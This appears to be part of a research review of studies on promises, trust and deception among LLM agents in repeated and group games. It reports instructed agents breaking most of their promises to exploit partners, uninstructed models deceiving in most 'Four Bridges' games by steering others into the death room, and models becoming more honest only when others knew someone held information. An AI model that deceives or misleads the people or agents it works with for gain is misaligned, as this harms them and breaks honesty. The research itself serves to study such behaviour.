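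### Repairing trust, or exploiting it

In repeated games, a hearer can compare earlier messages with what the speaker then did. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied this in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, using copies of Gemma 3 12B playing a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. The game reverses 10% of choices at random, so an agent can't be sure whether its partner meant to defect.

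Agents with no special instructions went straight back to cooperating after only 9% of mutual defections when they couldn't send messages, and after 22% when each could send a free one-sentence message every round. In one game, an agent announced that it was defecting this time but hoped for cooperation afterwards, and both agents soon went back to cooperating. Messages thus helped to repair trust, although the figures cover all mutual defections, not only those that began by accident.

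Agents told to deceive used the same messages to feign cooperation. They broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for agents without special instructions and none for agents told to be benevolent. Because they were following instructions, the 84% doesn't measure how often a model would lie without being told to. Breaking promises gained the deceptive agents little, because their partners could stop cooperating.

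The outcome was different in a four-player game in which agents either harvest apples or clean up the waste that reduces the harvest. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points per round when agents couldn't send messages and 7.13 when they could, while each partner's score fell from 2.14 to 1.38. Across the group games, deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. Refusing to clean would have punished the deceiver but also harmed the other agents.

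Tirapongprasert and colleagues also applied a classifier to the model's activations, and it perfectly separated promises that deceptive agents meant to break from those they meant to keep. However, the agents meant to keep only 25 of the 1,261 promises. The researchers also took the activations at the point where the model was stating its choice, so the classifier may have detected only whether the model was about to say "cooperate" or "defect". The result is evidence about the speaker's intention, but the study only inferred from behaviour what the deceptive agents expected their partners to believe.

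### Messages that steady behaviour

Messages can change behaviour even when they don't convey much. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, play four two-player games for ten rounds each. Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages, but only 18.9% of the time with a free message before each round. Messages reduced switching in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and story, and increased it in five, all framed as social or team situations.

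Two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, account for much of the average drop in switching. Without messages, they switched actions more than 90% of the time, even in a game where one of the two actions always gives a higher payoff. For them, messages mostly broke a pointless cycle. In the other two models, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B, switching fell by 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points. Cooperation and payoffs also rose overall, so the agents weren't just settling on an arbitrary action.

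Lorè and colleagues then replayed Qwen's decisions with different text in place of the partner's latest message. Compared with no message, the real message reduced expected switching by 13 points. Irrelevant text reduced it by 7 points, but the same text presented as the partner's message increased it by 8. Qwen therefore responded to what its partner said, although extra text in the prompt also reduced switching. For Falcon, irrelevant text reduced switching about as much as a real message did.

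The partner's recent behaviour also changed the effect of a message. In another replay, the researchers compared a message about mutual benefit with one that put the sender first. For Gemma, the messages' effects on switching differed by 12 points if the partner had just cooperated, and by 24 points in the opposite direction if it had just defected. These replays measure how a message changes the hearer's action, but not what the hearer believes about its partner or what the speaker believes about the hearer.

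### What agents think of each other's word

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured perceived reliability directly. In each round, five agents wrote private plans, announced their intended actions and then acted. Afterwards, each agent rated how much it trusted every other agent on a scale from 1 to 5, and it saw its own ratings before the next round.

In one game, the agents split a restaurant bill. Each does better by ordering the expensive meal, but all earn 3 if everybody orders the cheap one and only 2 if everybody orders the expensive one. When one Claude Opus 4.6 agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, about nine in ten first-round announcements were false, because agents promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, all five truthfully announced that they would order the expensive meal. Their trust in each other's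 announcements rose from about 1.3 to 4, but they still did not cooperate and earned only 2 each.

An agent could also earn less by believing announcements. A Llama 4 Maverick agent tended to order the cheap meal when the others promised to. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 per round while they earned 2.62, and this gap lasted all ten rounds. It did slightly worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else's promises.

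Agents often broke their announcements deliberately. In the games where GPT-5.2 and Llama broke them most, the agents had already planned more than 90% of these breaks in private. But a false announcement wasn't always an attempt to exploit anyone. Groups of only Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left them all better off than GPT-5.2's groups.

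*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of single-round games, found that nine models did not take the action they had announced in about 57% of cases, and that most did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. The researchers had assigned the announcements, which may be why the models didn't treat them as their own promises.

*When Agents Lie* used trust ratings to measure what hearers thought of speakers, but didn't ask speakers how much they expected others to trust them. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) also measures hearers' beliefs, recording how an accusation in the party game Werewolf changes an observer's beliefs about both the accuser and the accused. In *AVCORP* (2026), which uses a similar game, Avalon, an investigating agent writes down nested beliefs each round, but records the deeper ones only for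 players it strongly suspects. Such records could show what a hearer thinks a suspected deceiver wants it to believe.

### When the others know that somebody knows

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) uses the most recent models of any of these studies. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and any agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents sharing one get 1 each, and larger groups get nothing. One agent secretly learns which room is the death room.

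That agent has a reason to keep quiet. If everybody avoids the death room, four agents have to fit into three rooms, so they can average at most 1.5 points. If one of the others enters it, the remaining three can each have a room to themselves and score 2.

The informed agent acted deceptively in 73% of games, without any instruction to deceive. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The definition of deception is broad and includes staying silent or endorsing a plan that puts another agent in the death room. Grok mostly deceived in these ways, while the two Claude models usually suggested the death room to another agent.

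Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, without saying which agent it was. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, although the payoffs hadn't changed. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal affected only one model. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) told agents in a group investment game that the other players were human, AI or a mixture. This barely changed how often most models cooperated. Speakers may therefore respond more to what their hearers know than to whether they are human or AI, though the two experiments used different games and models.

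This experiment by Casey and colleagues is some of the best evidence that current models adjust their honesty to a hearer's beliefs. Once the others know that somebody has the information, the informed agent can expect them to be suspicious of silence or bad advice. But the experiment changed both what the others knew and what the informed agent knew about them. The others could then ask who had the information, and the informed agent may have been reacting to their questions. It may also have read the announcement as a hint that it was supposed to share. Telling only the informed agent that the others knew would rule out the effect of questions. The experiment changed the informed agent's beliefs about its hearers, but inferred the role of those beliefs from the agent's behaviour.

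Honest warnings didn't always work either. The other agents often challenged them, and agents that did were twice as likely to enter the death room as agents that didn't.
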